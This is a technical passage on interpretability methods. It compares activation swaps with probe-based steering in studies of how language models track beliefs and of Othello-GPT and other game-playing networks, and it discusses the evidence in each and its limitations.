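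The visibility lookback may not be specific to beliefs. The prompt states when observing an action produces a belief, so the model may be following a rule about access that would also work for two clerks when one can open the other's files. An experimenter could test this by copying the visibility vectors from a story about file access into a story about belief. If the answer changed to "coffee", the mechanism would be more general than belief. If it didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the subspaces already differ between two sets of belief stories.

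Retrieval alone is not enough for questions about nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben believes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on such questions. When the models were right, hiding the paragraph with the event that settles the question lowered the log-probability of the answer by 12 to 17 nats, making the answer at least 160,000 times less likely. Hiding the paragraphs that matter only for simpler versions of the question had a much smaller effect, so the models were relying on the right part of the story.

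Many of the models' mistakes were correct answers to a simpler question. With two levels of belief, most errors gave Ben's own belief instead of what Anna thinks it is. With four levels, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's matched the answer to a shorter version of the question. In such cases, the paragraph for the shorter question usually had the largest effect on the answer. The models could evidently find and report a fact, but they used the wrong character's point of view. A two-character story with one level of belief hardly tests whether a model uses the right one.

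CausalToM also leaves out false beliefs, which psychologists usually rely on to test for an understanding of belief. Someone fills each container once, nobody changes the contents afterwards, and the visibility sentences are always accurate, so a character either has a true belief or has none. The CausalToM swaps therefore can't show how a model answers when a character believes something that is no longer true. Prakash and colleagues describe their results as covering false beliefs, but only the BigToM stories contain any, and the researchers call the evidence from those stories preliminary.

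## Telling what a character believes from what is true

When a character has a false belief, a model has to keep two values for the same object. Steele and colleagues used short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and randomised the order of the two sentences. The right ending for "Anna thinks the cup is" is "blue", and for "In fact the cup is" it is "red". Given only "The cup is", models usually answer "red".

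Steele and colleagues explain that a model could do this in two ways. It could store a labelled value, such as "blue, according to Anna". Or it could store "blue" without indicating whose colour it is, and use something else to choose between the two colours when asked.

Their July 2026 preprint tests these explanations with subspaces learned by DAS. The main models were Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, none of them trained to follow instructions. These models tended to repeat the latest colour, so the researchers added a few worked examples in different wording before each text. The models then answered 90% to 98% of the belief questions and at least 97% of the reality questions correctly.

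### A colour without an owner

The researchers first trained a *value subspace* (they call it a "value slot") at the colour word. Swapping it between two texts changes the answer about Anna's belief to the source's colour. They then used the same subspace to swap colours in questions about reality. If $f$ is the share of swaps that give the source's colour, the score is

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{f_{\text{other question}} - f_{\text{random subspace}}}{f_{\text{own question}} - f_{\text{random subspace}}}$$

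A score of 1 means that the subspace controls the other question as well as the one it was trained on. The scores were 0.95 for Qwen, 0.89 for Mistral and 0.87 for OLMo-2. Replacing the colours with materials gave 0.94 in Qwen. So this subspace holds a value without marking whether it is Anna's belief or the truth.

That is less surprising than it may sound, because the base and the source have different colour words at the copied token. Swapping whatever identifies the word is close to editing "blue" to "red" in the text, which would change the answer in either sentence. In the preprint's introductory example, the copy instead happens "at the moment of answering", where it could carry over a finished answer. Either way, we mainly learn that the model encodes believed and true colours in much the same directions.

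### Selecting belief or reality

The more informative swap is at the last token of the question, where the researchers trained a *selecting subspace* (their "router"). The source text is about a different object in a different colour. For example, if the base is the text about Anna's cup, ending in "The cup is", the source could be about someone's belief that a bowl is green.

| What the copied subspace supplies | Predicted answer |
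|---|---|
| the source's colour | green |
| an instruction to select the belief | blue |
| nothing the model uses | red |

When the swap went from a source about Anna's belief into a question about reality, each model answered with the colour Anna believed to be true in the base text, not the source's colour, in all 90 test cases. The reverse swap always produced the base text's true colour.

The text contains only two colours, so a swap that merely disrupts "red" might also produce "blue". The researchers therefore ran cross-tests, using the subspace trained to select belief for the swap that should select reality, and vice versa. If a single variable selected between belief and reality, each subspace should work for both swaps.

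| Model | Belief subspace used to select reality | Reality subspace used to select belief |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A score of 1 means the full effect of the right subspace. In other Qwen runs, the wrong subspace scored up to 0.28. Before running Mistral and OLMo-2, the researchers set 0.30 as the limit for calling the subspaces separate, so those two models' near-zero scores are the best evidence of separation. The two subspaces are also nearly perpendicular. But the two directions of the test start from differently worded questions, which may account for some of the separation.

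In another control, copying the belief selector into a question that already asks about a belief should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted the answers. In the main text, Steele and colleagues report this failure for Qwen and call the test uninformative for Mistral, where 66.7% of answers were preserved, compared with 63.3% for a random subspace. According to an appendix, the control failed on every model. They attribute the problem to source vectors that differ slightly from those the model normally produces for such questions. Whatever the cause, the swap seems to transfer more than the choice between belief and reality.

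They also removed the selecting subspaces in ordinary runs, with no source text. The table shows accuracy before and after removing the subspace that matches the question.

| Model | Belief questions | Reality questions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 95.6% → 0.0% | 100% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

Removing the other selecting subspace, or a random one of the same size, had little effect. Removing the relevant one moved the models towards the other colour in the text rather than making them guess at random. They evidently still had information about both colours but could no longer pick the right one. Questions explicitly about reality also need this selection, so the models don't default to the truth when nothing selects the belief.

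This makes it more likely that the models use these subspaces when nobody intervenes. It isn't conclusive, because in Makelov and colleagues' small network a removal can also act through a route the network doesn't normally use.

All these texts come from a few short templates with a small set of colours, and the researchers describe the experiments as controlled tests of a mechanism, not a broad benchmark. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy also depends on which texts are chosen. It met the researchers' accuracy requirements on only one of five samples, while the 14B model met them on all five.

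### What a probe finds at the colour word

In layers 1 to 28 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the colour word classified perfectly whether the word belonged to the belief sentence or the reality sentence. However, the value subspace at the same token does not select between the two. Someone relying on the probe would conclude that the model separates belief from reality at that token, but swapping only the value subspace there would show no separation.

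The probe's success is easy to explain. "Anna believes" or "In reality" comes just before the colour, so attention can copy that context into the colour's vector. Earlier probes had a harder task. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 2024 experiments on false-belief stories, in which probes on attention heads separately read the protagonist's belief and the true state of the world.

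But the label at the colour word may still matter. To answer a question about Anna, the model must find the colour in her sentence, so something has to distinguish that colour's vector from the other one. In the lookback described by Prakash and colleagues, the label would be part of the address and the selecting subspace part of the pointer. Steele and colleagues consider this link to the pointer possible, but say it still has to be tested on the queries that attention heads form.

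Researchers could also test the label directly by swapping the labels of the two colour words and leaving the colours alone, as Feng and Steinhardt did with their binding markers. If the model then answered "red" for Anna, it would be using the label. According to the preprint's title, the separation happens in the selection step, but the value swaps don't rule out that the label also plays a part.

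### Stated and inferred beliefs

The texts so far state Anna's belief, but in the painted-cup stories described earlier, the model has to infer what a character believes. If Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red and Carol sees only Anna paint it, then Carol should think the cup is blue. The researchers trained one value subspace on stated beliefs and another on inferred ones, then tested each subspace on the other kind of belief.

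| Model | Trained on stated, tested on inferred | Trained on inferred, tested on stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.89 |

The scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 across the models without instruction training. The two subspaces have eight dimensions each and share about three. Steele and colleagues conclude that a lookback computes the inferred belief and writes it into the same subspace that holds stated beliefs.

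The order of the words makes this conclusion doubtful. The word "blue" comes before any mention of Carol, so the vector at "blue" cannot contain anything about her belief. Swapping that vector changes the colour Anna painted the cup, and the model then infers Carol's belief from the changed event. The transfer would show that the model uses colours stored in a similar format for both kinds of question, but not that it stores the inferred belief in that format. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't located the inference step inside the network.

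Later events can also override a stated belief. In 80 texts given to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, someone repainted an object after the text had stated a character's belief about its colour. The model changed its answer to the new colour 91% of the time when the character saw the repainting, and kept the stated colour 84% of the time when she didn't. The test measured only answers, so it doesn't show how the model combines the stated belief with the later event.

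### Paintings, memories and hypothetical worlds

A text can also give one object two colours without mentioning beliefs. A cup can be blue in reality and green in a painting, or blue today and green yesterday. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested whether models use the same selecting subspace for all these types of context. They trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one type, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", and applied it unchanged to the others.

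| Model | Transfer between types | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66 to 0.74 |

The researchers had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as one shared mechanism, and two of the three models only just reach it. The models are also small, and in their belief experiments, Steele and colleagues found that a 3B model could not reliably distinguish a belief from a conflicting fact, even with worked examples. So the transfer to belief sentences may have more to do with reading a stated colour than with telling belief from truth.

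Random controls were especially important here. Swapping a single random direction in Qwen gave the target colour in 58% of cases, compared with 88% for one learned direction and 100% for four. Steering with the average difference between the two contexts changed 48% of answers, which is within the range of 16% to 58% for 20 random directions of the same strength. With only one random direction as a control, the steering could have looked either very effective or useless.

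Combined contexts seem to need their own selectors. For example, "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" is about a past belief, which can differ from her present one.

| Combination | Transfer of the value subspace | Transfer of the selecting subspace |
|---|---|---|
| past belief and present belief | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| painting of a photograph | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| photograph of a painting | 0.89 | at most 0.02 |
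| painting within a belief | 0.97 | at most 0.02 |

Steele and colleagues suggest that simple contexts other than reality share one selector, and that reality has a different one. They leave open whether the selectors for two such contexts can be separated. A shared selector would not be enough for a text that gives both Anna's belief and the colour in a painting, because the model would still need a way to distinguish them.

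The colour that a model reports can also differ from the colour it uses in its reasoning. In another experiment, a rule sent blue and green objects to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping a subspace trained on the reported colour changed that colour every time but never changed who received the object. Swapping a subspace trained on the recipient always changed the recipient, and changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where swapping the colour subspace also changed the recipient 49% of the time. Changing a model's answer about a belief therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use the new belief in its later reasoning.

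### Beliefs about beliefs

Steele and colleagues apply the same tests to nested beliefs. In one of their texts, Ben falsely believes that a cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the model has to say what colour Anna thinks Ben believes it is. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a value subspace trained on simple beliefs transferred to nested ones with a score of 0.90, and the reverse transfer scored 1.00. They conclude that the model uses the same value subspace for both.

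But the answer, "blue", is also what Ben believes, so a model could ignore Anna and get it right. *Beyond Belief Nesting* found that such shortcuts are common. In one existing benchmark, only 2.5% of the questions with four levels of belief depended on a separate event for each level. Transfer on a text like the one about Ben and Anna is therefore weak evidence about how a model handles nesting.

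Steele and colleagues avoided this problem when they studied the selecting subspace by using a text with three colours, in which the nested belief differed from the simple one. In Qwen2.5-14B, the selectors for the two beliefs did not transfer to each other at all. The third colour also makes it less likely that the swap works merely by disrupting the usual answer. This result comes from one model, and the researchers treat it as preliminary.

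*Beyond Belief Nesting* reports swaps on questions with three levels, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks. The two questions in each pair differed in one name. The researchers copied the whole vector at one token and layer from one question to the other, and recorded how often the answer changed. In both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, information about the changed name moved from that name to the last token, at similar depths whichever of the three names differed. Swapping the vectors at the other names had little effect, apart from a weak signal at the later names when the first name differed.

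If the model had computed Amy's view at her name, then passed it to Ben's name and on to Carol's, swaps at the later names should have had a strong effect. The results fit better with a model that combines the names at the last token, which is also where Steele and colleagues found the selecting subspace. The researchers do not rule out intermediate representations of nested beliefs, and neither study shows how the model would combine the names.

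The models' errors also suggest that selection is the weak step. When a model wrongly gave the answer to a simpler question, hiding the paragraph that settles the full question lowered the log-probability of that answer by only 0.01 nats in Gemma and 0.13 in Qwen. Hiding the paragraph that settles the simpler question lowered it by 12.6 and 11.2 nats. Both models answered only about 10% of the nested questions correctly when no shortcut was available.

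### Attention heads for belief and for fact

The texts about cups all state the true colour. A model may also have to distinguish a character's belief from something it learned in training. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that plans and runs interpretability experiments, and reports its results on this problem. One text says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles, then asks either what James thinks or where the final is really held. The right answer to the second question is New Jersey, which the text doesn't mention. The paper calls this question "personal belief", meaning the model's own belief.

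The agents ranked attention heads by how strongly their weights affected each kind of answer, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero. These are the accuracies for Pythia-1B, where guessing would give 50%:

| Heads set to zero | What James thinks | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| none | 86% | 78% |
| one head in layer 4 | 34% | 71% |
| three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 100% | 21% |

Zeroing random heads changed little. Both large drops end well below 50%, so the model came to favour the wrong answer rather than losing track of the possible answers. Steele and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed a selecting subspace. The rise to 100% in the last row suggests that the two sets of heads compete, since the model reports James's belief more reliably once the heads that favour the fact are removed.

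The division into a few heads doesn't hold in larger models. Answers about reality depended on nine heads in Qwen2.5-3B, and the agents had to select the top 25 in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B. In each model Steele and colleagues tested in their work on paintings, the main heads that bring the painted colour to the output were also separate from those for the real colour. In Pythia-2.8B these heads are in layers 16 to 20, while the agents' belief head for that model is in layer 5. The two results could still be compatible if the early head helps identify whose view the question is about and later heads write the answer, but neither paper tests this.

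The agents also used the heads to improve the models' answers. A probe classified each question, and the system amplified the matching heads. Accuracy rose by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. The gain was largest in the smallest model, where the agents could not isolate the heads cleanly, so the gains are weak evidence for a clean division between the heads.

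Zeroing a head can show that an answer depends on it, but not what the head contributes, which a swap could reveal. Suppose the question in the base input is where the World Cup final really is. The source input states that Mary believes the Olympics are in Rome, and its question is where she thinks they are. If copying the belief head's output from the source changes the base answer to "Los Angeles", where Mary believes the final is, the head carries the choice of whose view to report. If the answer becomes "Rome", the head carries the location.

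## Swapping a board square compared with steering along a probe direction

The best-known edits of a world state inside a sequence model come from work on the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from a network's activations, then used the probes to change the state that the activations encoded. These edits were not swaps, because the new state of the square did not come from the network's activations on another input.

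Most of these experiments use Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it to continue lists of moves. It has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and it is never given a board, the rules or which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice of next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version that never saw one of the four opening moves in training still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

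### Reading the board

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer. A probe with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, so they concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works if it labels pieces "mine" and "yours" (the colours of the player whose turn it is and the opponent) instead of "black" and "white". Accuracy at the best layer rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

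The old labels failed because a direction that stands for black at one move stands for white at the next, so no single direction means "black" throughout a game. The 75% figure is about what we would expect from a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc, since roughly half of all squares are empty over the course of a game.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout, so the result is not specific to Othello-GPT. But a probe can decode a board state that the network doesn't use, so the edits are also needed to test whether the network uses it.

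### Editing a disc

One of the games described earlier goes d3, c3, f5, e3, c2. It is then White's turn, and the disc on d4 is white. White can play c1, d2, d6, e6, f4 or f6. If only the disc on d4 were changed to black, White could play c1, c5, e6 or f6. An edit that turns d4 black should therefore remove d2, d6 and f4 from the legal moves and add c5.

Li and colleagues made such edits by gradient descent. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation vector $x$ until the probe reported the board they wanted:

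$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

Here $L$ is the probe's error relative to the desired board, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The edit changed only the vector at the last token, first at the fourth layer and then at each layer above it.

Each edit was scored by comparing the network's top $N$ choices with the $N$ legal moves on the desired board. The error count is the number of illegal moves among those choices plus the number of legal moves missing from them. In the d4 example, $N$ is 4, so a network that ignored the edit would choose four of the original six moves and make between two and six errors.

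Nanda and colleagues used the same score to evaluate a much simpler edit. They added a scaled probe direction to the residual stream at every layer. For example, they added the "mine" direction for a square to turn the opponent's disc there into the player's. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

| Edit | Change to the board | Errors with no edit | Errors after the edit |
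|---|---|---|---|
| gradient steps | flip a disc, giving a board that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| gradient steps | flip a disc, giving a board that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| adding a probe direction | flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| adding a probe direction | erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Every illegal move among the top $N$ pushes out a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of the edited boards had none. The score is lenient in that it takes the number of legal moves as given, so it doesn't show how sharply the network separates legal from illegal moves after an edit.

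Could the added direction simply favour certain moves, without any use of the board? At the very end of the network, it could do nothing else. If $U$ is the matrix that turns the last vector into scores for the possible moves, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

$$U(h + \gamma w) = Uh + \gamma\,Uw$$

The extra term $\gamma\,Uw$ is the same for every game, but the moves that become legal when a disc changes colour depend on the discs around it. A fixed bonus for certain moves could not give the right answer on a thousand different boards, so layers after the edit must combine the changed square with the rest of the position. This is strong evidence that the network uses its record of the board.

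Flipping a disc's colour is better evidence of a learned record than erasing the disc. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes that a record counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. A disc's colour meets this condition because it depends on which later moves trapped the disc. Whether a square is empty does not, since a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its token has appeared in the list of moves.

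### Edits that the network undoes

An edit at a single layer often doesn't last. In one example from Li and colleagues, an edit flipped the disc on c4, but the probe's output at the next layer showed the original colour again. The edit changed only the last token's vector, and attention kept bringing in information from earlier tokens, whose vectors still reflected the original game. When the researchers repeated the edit at higher layers, the disc kept its new colour.

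Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers to change the predictions. They suggest this is because information that lower layers wrote before the edit may remain in the residual stream, or because the network may compensate for the disturbance, as other researchers have seen language models do.

The same researchers found that, besides the board directions, a direction for whether the last move flipped a given disc also affects the predicted moves. Subtracting it for one of the flipped discs made the predictions fit a board on which that disc had not flipped, reducing the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. Changing a disc only along the "mine" and "yours" directions may therefore produce a vector with a combination that never occurs in play, such as a disc in its new colour with no sign that it has just flipped.

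A successful edit also doesn't show that the network always works out the legal moves from the board. From about move 30 onwards, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board. The network may have a simpler method for late positions, when few squares are empty. Flipping a disc in these positions still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 before the edit, so an edit can evidently control the output even when the network may have another way of reaching it.

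### One probe direction for several games

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) used steering to test whether a network represents the board separately for each game. They trained networks the same size as Othello-GPT on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant with different rules. In one variant, *NoMidFlip*, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, *DelFlank*, the trapped discs disappear, and a player can place a disc next to any disc of the same colour.

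They trained separate probes for the two games. To change a square, they replaced the vector $h$ at each of the eight layers with

$$h + \gamma w$$

where $w$ is the probe's weight vector for the new state of the square and $\gamma$ is 5. Steering one game with the other game's probe worked nearly as well as using the matching probe. They conclude that the network uses a shared representation of the board for both games.

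The size of the edit weakens this conclusion for the less similar pair of games. The probe directions for Othello and DelFlank have an average cosine similarity of about 0.67. If the vectors have the same length, adding 5 units along one direction moves the activations about 3.35 units along the other. If 2 units are enough to flip a disc, steering with either probe will flip it, and the experiment can't show how much worse the wrong probe is.

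Repeating the edit makes this more likely. A vector added to the residual stream at one layer remains at the next unless the network cancels it. Nanda and colleagues found that the probes for different layers have similar directions, so eight additions of $5w$ could total as much as $40w$. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that editing every layer may go too far and that they did not fully optimise $\gamma$. Testing a series of smaller $\gamma$ values would show whether the matching probe starts to work sooner.

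### The same operation with a different size

Steering and swapping are easier to compare when both act along the same direction. For a single probe direction $w$, the subspace swap described earlier becomes

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \frac{w \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

This is steering with a particular value of $\gamma$, namely the fraction in front of $w$. The source run sets it.

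Suppose a network's vectors have two numbers each, and a probe with $w = (1, 2)$ gives a positive score if the disc on d4 is "mine" and a negative one if it is "yours". The base vector is $(-4, 1)$, which scores $-4 + 2 = -2$, or "yours". The vector from a first source game is $(2, 3)$, which scores $2 + 6 = 8$, or "mine".

1. The difference between source and base is $(6, 2)$.
2. Its product with $w$ is $6 + 4 = 10$, and $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 5$, so $\gamma = 2$.
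3. The swap adds $2w = (2, 4)$ to the base, which gives $(-2, 5)$, with a score of 8.

A second source game has the vector $(-1, 2)$, which gives a smaller $\gamma$. In the last row, the experimenter sets $\gamma$ to 5 without looking at any source game.

| Edit | $\gamma$ | New vector | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | (−4, 1) | −2 |
| swap from the first source | 2 | (−2, 5) | 8 |
| swap from the second source | 1 | (−3, 3) | 3 |
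| steering | 5 | (1, 11) | 23 |

All three edits turn "yours" into "mine" and leave the perpendicular part of the vector unchanged. But the swaps give d4 a score it had in a real game, while steering raises the score to nearly three times the larger of those two. A network could respond to a score of 23 but not to the difference between −2 and 3. Steering would then succeed even though the ordinary difference between games has no effect.

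The two edits also differ in size when the new value is the same as the old one. If d4 is "yours" in the source too, with the same score, $\gamma$ is zero and the swap changes nothing. Steering always adds its vector, so steering toward "mine" raises the score of a disc that is already "mine".

Most swaps in earlier sections copied a whole vector or a larger subspace, which adds further differences.

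| | Whole-vector swap | Swap along a probe direction | Steering along a probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter needs | a source input | a source input and a probe | a probe |
| The new value comes from | the source run | the source run | the experimenter's choice of direction |
| Size of the change | set by the source | set by the source | set by the experimenter |
| What else changes at that address | everything on which the two runs differ | whatever overlaps with the direction | whatever overlaps with the direction |
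| Repeating it at several layers | resets the value each time | resets the value each time | adds to the earlier edits |
| Values it can produce | those that some input produces | those that some input produces, possibly in a new combination | any |

The gradient edits fall between swaps and steering. The probe determines the size of each edit, because the gradient shrinks as the probe becomes confident in the new board. But unlike a swap, a gradient edit uses no source run, so there is no reference for how confident the probe would be in a real game.

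Any edit along one square's probe direction also changes the readings for squares whose directions overlap with it. If the unit vectors for d4 and d5 have a cosine similarity of 0.2, moving 5 units along the d4 direction also changes the reading for d5 by 1 unit. Such overlaps are likely, because in plots by Li and colleagues the probe directions for the 64 squares roughly form a grid, which suggests that the directions for neighbouring squares are related. A swap that adds 1 or 2 units disturbs the neighbours less than steering that adds 5.

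The table has no row for the predicted output because the prediction depends on the causal model, not on the edit. In Othello, a simulator gives the complete set of legal moves for the new board, whether the experimenter swaps a square or steers along a probe direction. Many steering experiments on language have no such model and only check whether the output moves in the expected direction, but this is a choice of experimental design. The Othello edits were tested against a whole set of legal moves, which is more demanding than the single predicted word used to test many swaps.

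### Copying activations between boards

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, made swaps between Tic-Tac-Toe boards using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model they had trained by reinforcement learning to choose the best move from a description of the board in words. They built 100 pairs of boards. The boards in each pair differ only in the position of one of the opponent's pieces. The same player moves next on both boards, and each board has a single best move, which differs between the two.

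The following invented pair meets these conditions. The squares are numbered 1 to 9 from left to right, starting with the top row. X is to move and has pieces on 5 and 9.

| | O's pieces | Best move for X |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 and 2 | 3, to block the top row |
| Source | 1 and 4 | 7, to block the left column |

The researchers replaced the base run's whole residual-stream vector at the answer position with the source run's. If this vector carries the board information the model needs to choose a move, the model should now choose the best move for the source board.

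| Vector copied | Pairs with the source board's best move |
|---|---|
| none | 10 of 100 |
| layer 25 of 28, from the paired board | 66 of 100 |
| layer 13, 17 or 21, from the paired board | no change in behaviour |

The predicted move is also the source run's answer, as it is for any pair that differs in a single fact, and layer 25 is close to the end of the network. The copied vector could therefore hold either the position of the pieces or a move the model has already chosen. The results fit the second explanation well. Without a swap, the model found the base board's best move on 72 of the 100 pairs. If it plays the source boards equally well, a swap that always carried over its chosen move would score about 72.

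A control with unrelated boards suggests that the copied vector does not simply hold a finished move. Nagar and Tan report in their appendix that copying the vector from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12 of 100 cases. A finished move should transfer from any board, so if the appendix is right, the last three layers must still compare the copied vector with the base board in some way. The main text describes the control less precisely, as moving the prediction in 12 cases. If those were cases where the model chose the *paired* board's best move, the control would not test whether the vector holds a finished move, and 12 would be close to the 10 without a swap.

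The model may still have a record of the board at layers 13, 17 and 21, despite the lack of effect there. The prompt lists the squares at earlier tokens, and the model may not move information about the relevant ones to the answer position until later layers. Swaps at those earlier tokens would test this.

Moving a piece empties one square and fills another, so the pairs do not isolate a single square either. In Tic-Tac-Toe this is unavoidable, because two legal boards that differ in only one square always differ in whose turn it is as well. X always has either as many pieces as O or one more, so changing an X to an O, which alters the difference by two, is never legal. Adding or removing one piece makes it the other player's turn. The paper's appendix outlines a procedure for comparing boards that differ in one square, but the reported results are for pairs in which a piece was moved.

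### Two tests in the same network

Nagar and Tan also steered the Tic-Tac-Toe model, but along a direction for whose turn it is. They took the average activations on boards where X is to move, subtracted the average on boards where O is to move, and added multiples of the difference at each of six layers. The model uses different numbers for X's and O's moves, so a successful edit should make it output a move for the other player. This never happened at any layer or strength. Random directions of the same length disrupted the output when they were large enough.

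The paper concludes that the probe direction for the player to move doesn't drive the choice of move by itself, and that the swap and the steering support the same account. A linear probe could identify the player to move perfectly, so the result is a good example of information that is readable but may not be used. However, the prompt states whose turn it is, and later layers can read it from there again. Othello-GPT undid single-layer edits in much the same way, so steering several layers together would be a better test of whether the direction matters.

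The swap changed the position of a piece and the steering changed the player to move, so this is not a direct comparison of the two methods. In a fair comparison, both methods would change the same variable at the same layers and tokens.

A study of route planning has the same limitation. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, examined a network called LEHD, which builds a short tour through a set of points by choosing one point at a time. They trained probes to predict which points the network would visit several steps later, then steered those points' vectors $r$ to favour a different route:

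$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

This scaling raises the probe's score by exactly $\alpha$, because $w \cdot w = \lVert w \rVert^2$. It makes edits comparable between layers even if their probes' weight vectors differ in length. The researchers still had to choose $\alpha$ rather than take a value from another route, and they set it to 5 in the comparison with random directions.

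The swap replaced the vector of the tour's starting point with that of a point the tour had already visited. Some replacements lay in a very different direction but at a similar distance, and others lay in a similar direction but at a different distance, so the effects of direction and distance could be tested separately. The swap and the steering again concern different variables. The paper reports that the steering supports a role for the planned points in the next decision, and that the starting point affects the route more broadly.

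### What only one of them can test

Steering can test states that no source input can supply, such as a board with one disc erased, which no Othello game of the same length can produce. Nanda and colleagues' erasures still had the fewest errors of any edit, and Li and colleagues' edits also worked on boards that no game can reach. Swaps provide evidence only for what Lorenz and Tull call an interchange abstraction, while edits that produce impossible boards provide partial evidence for the stronger constructive abstraction.

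Steering can also change a fact that two matched inputs can't isolate. Chawla and colleagues' mixed networks can receive lists of moves that are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip. A second run on the same list would produce the same activations, while any list that settles which game is being played must contain different moves. The researchers learned directions for the two games in a few components around layers 4 and 5 and steered along them. Of the probability given to moves legal in only one of the games, Othello's share was 48% with no edit, 68% after steering towards Othello and 1% after steering towards NoMidFlip. Steering a different attention head in layer 5 left the share unchanged.

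Steering needs no source game, so it is easy to test every square of one position. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and recorded how much less likely the network's chosen move became. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that make the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which is expected if it had learned something about good moves. Swapping would require a separate matched game for every square, and for many squares no such game exists.

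Steering also has no source answer to carry over. The layer-25 swap in Tic-Tac-Toe may have transferred a finished move, but a direction for one square is the same for every board, so it can't contain the right move for a particular one. However, steering requires a probe and enough labelled examples to train it. Chawla and colleagues used 100,000 games.

A swap can show that the differences between ordinary runs are large enough to affect the model's output. Steering at a strength of 5 in eight layers can show this only if the experimenter also measures how far real games differ along the same direction. A whole-vector swap can also reveal a representation that no probe has found or that is spread over several directions. If flipping a disc along the probe's direction fails but copying the whole vector works, the probe has probably missed part of what the network uses.

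Only a swap can test whether the network treats two histories with the same outcome alike, as in the earlier control with two Othello games that reach the same board. Othello-GPT trained on random games might pass this test, but there is reason to doubt that the championship version would. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues found this version can predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Steering a square would not detect this dependence on the sequence of moves, because it leaves the rest of the game's history in place.

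The d4 example allows a direct comparison in Othello-GPT. An experimenter could take the game that leaves d4 white as the base and its matching game, which leaves d4 black, as the source. There are then four edits to make at the last token, using the same layers each time:

1. Copy the whole vector from the source game.
2. Copy only the part along the probe's direction for d4.
3. Steer along that direction with a fixed $\gamma$.
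4. Steer along a random direction with a change of the same length.

If the network uses the probe's direction at its ordinary size, the first three edits should all remove d2, d6 and f4 from White's legal moves and add c5. If only the first edit works, either the network stores part of the disc's colour outside that direction, or the copied vector contains the predicted moves. Repeating the edits at lower layers would help distinguish these cases. If the third edit works and the second doesn't, steering has changed the network's activations by more than the difference between these two games would.

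## When a swap gives a misleading result

In a *false positive*, the output changes as predicted, but the model doesn't normally use the copied activations in the way the hypothesis claims. In a *false negative*, the output stays the same even though the model does use a record of the variable. False positives can come from text edits, from copying an answer the model has already computed, from learned subspaces that activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, from combinations of activations that no input produces, and from swaps that change a different variable from the one the experimenter named.

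### Combinations that no input produces

A swapped run mixes parts of two runs. In the key story, the copied vector fits a blue box, while the vectors in the first sentence fit a red one. Each part occurs in an ordinary run, but the model would not compute both for any single story with this wording. A subspace swap creates such a mixture inside one vector.

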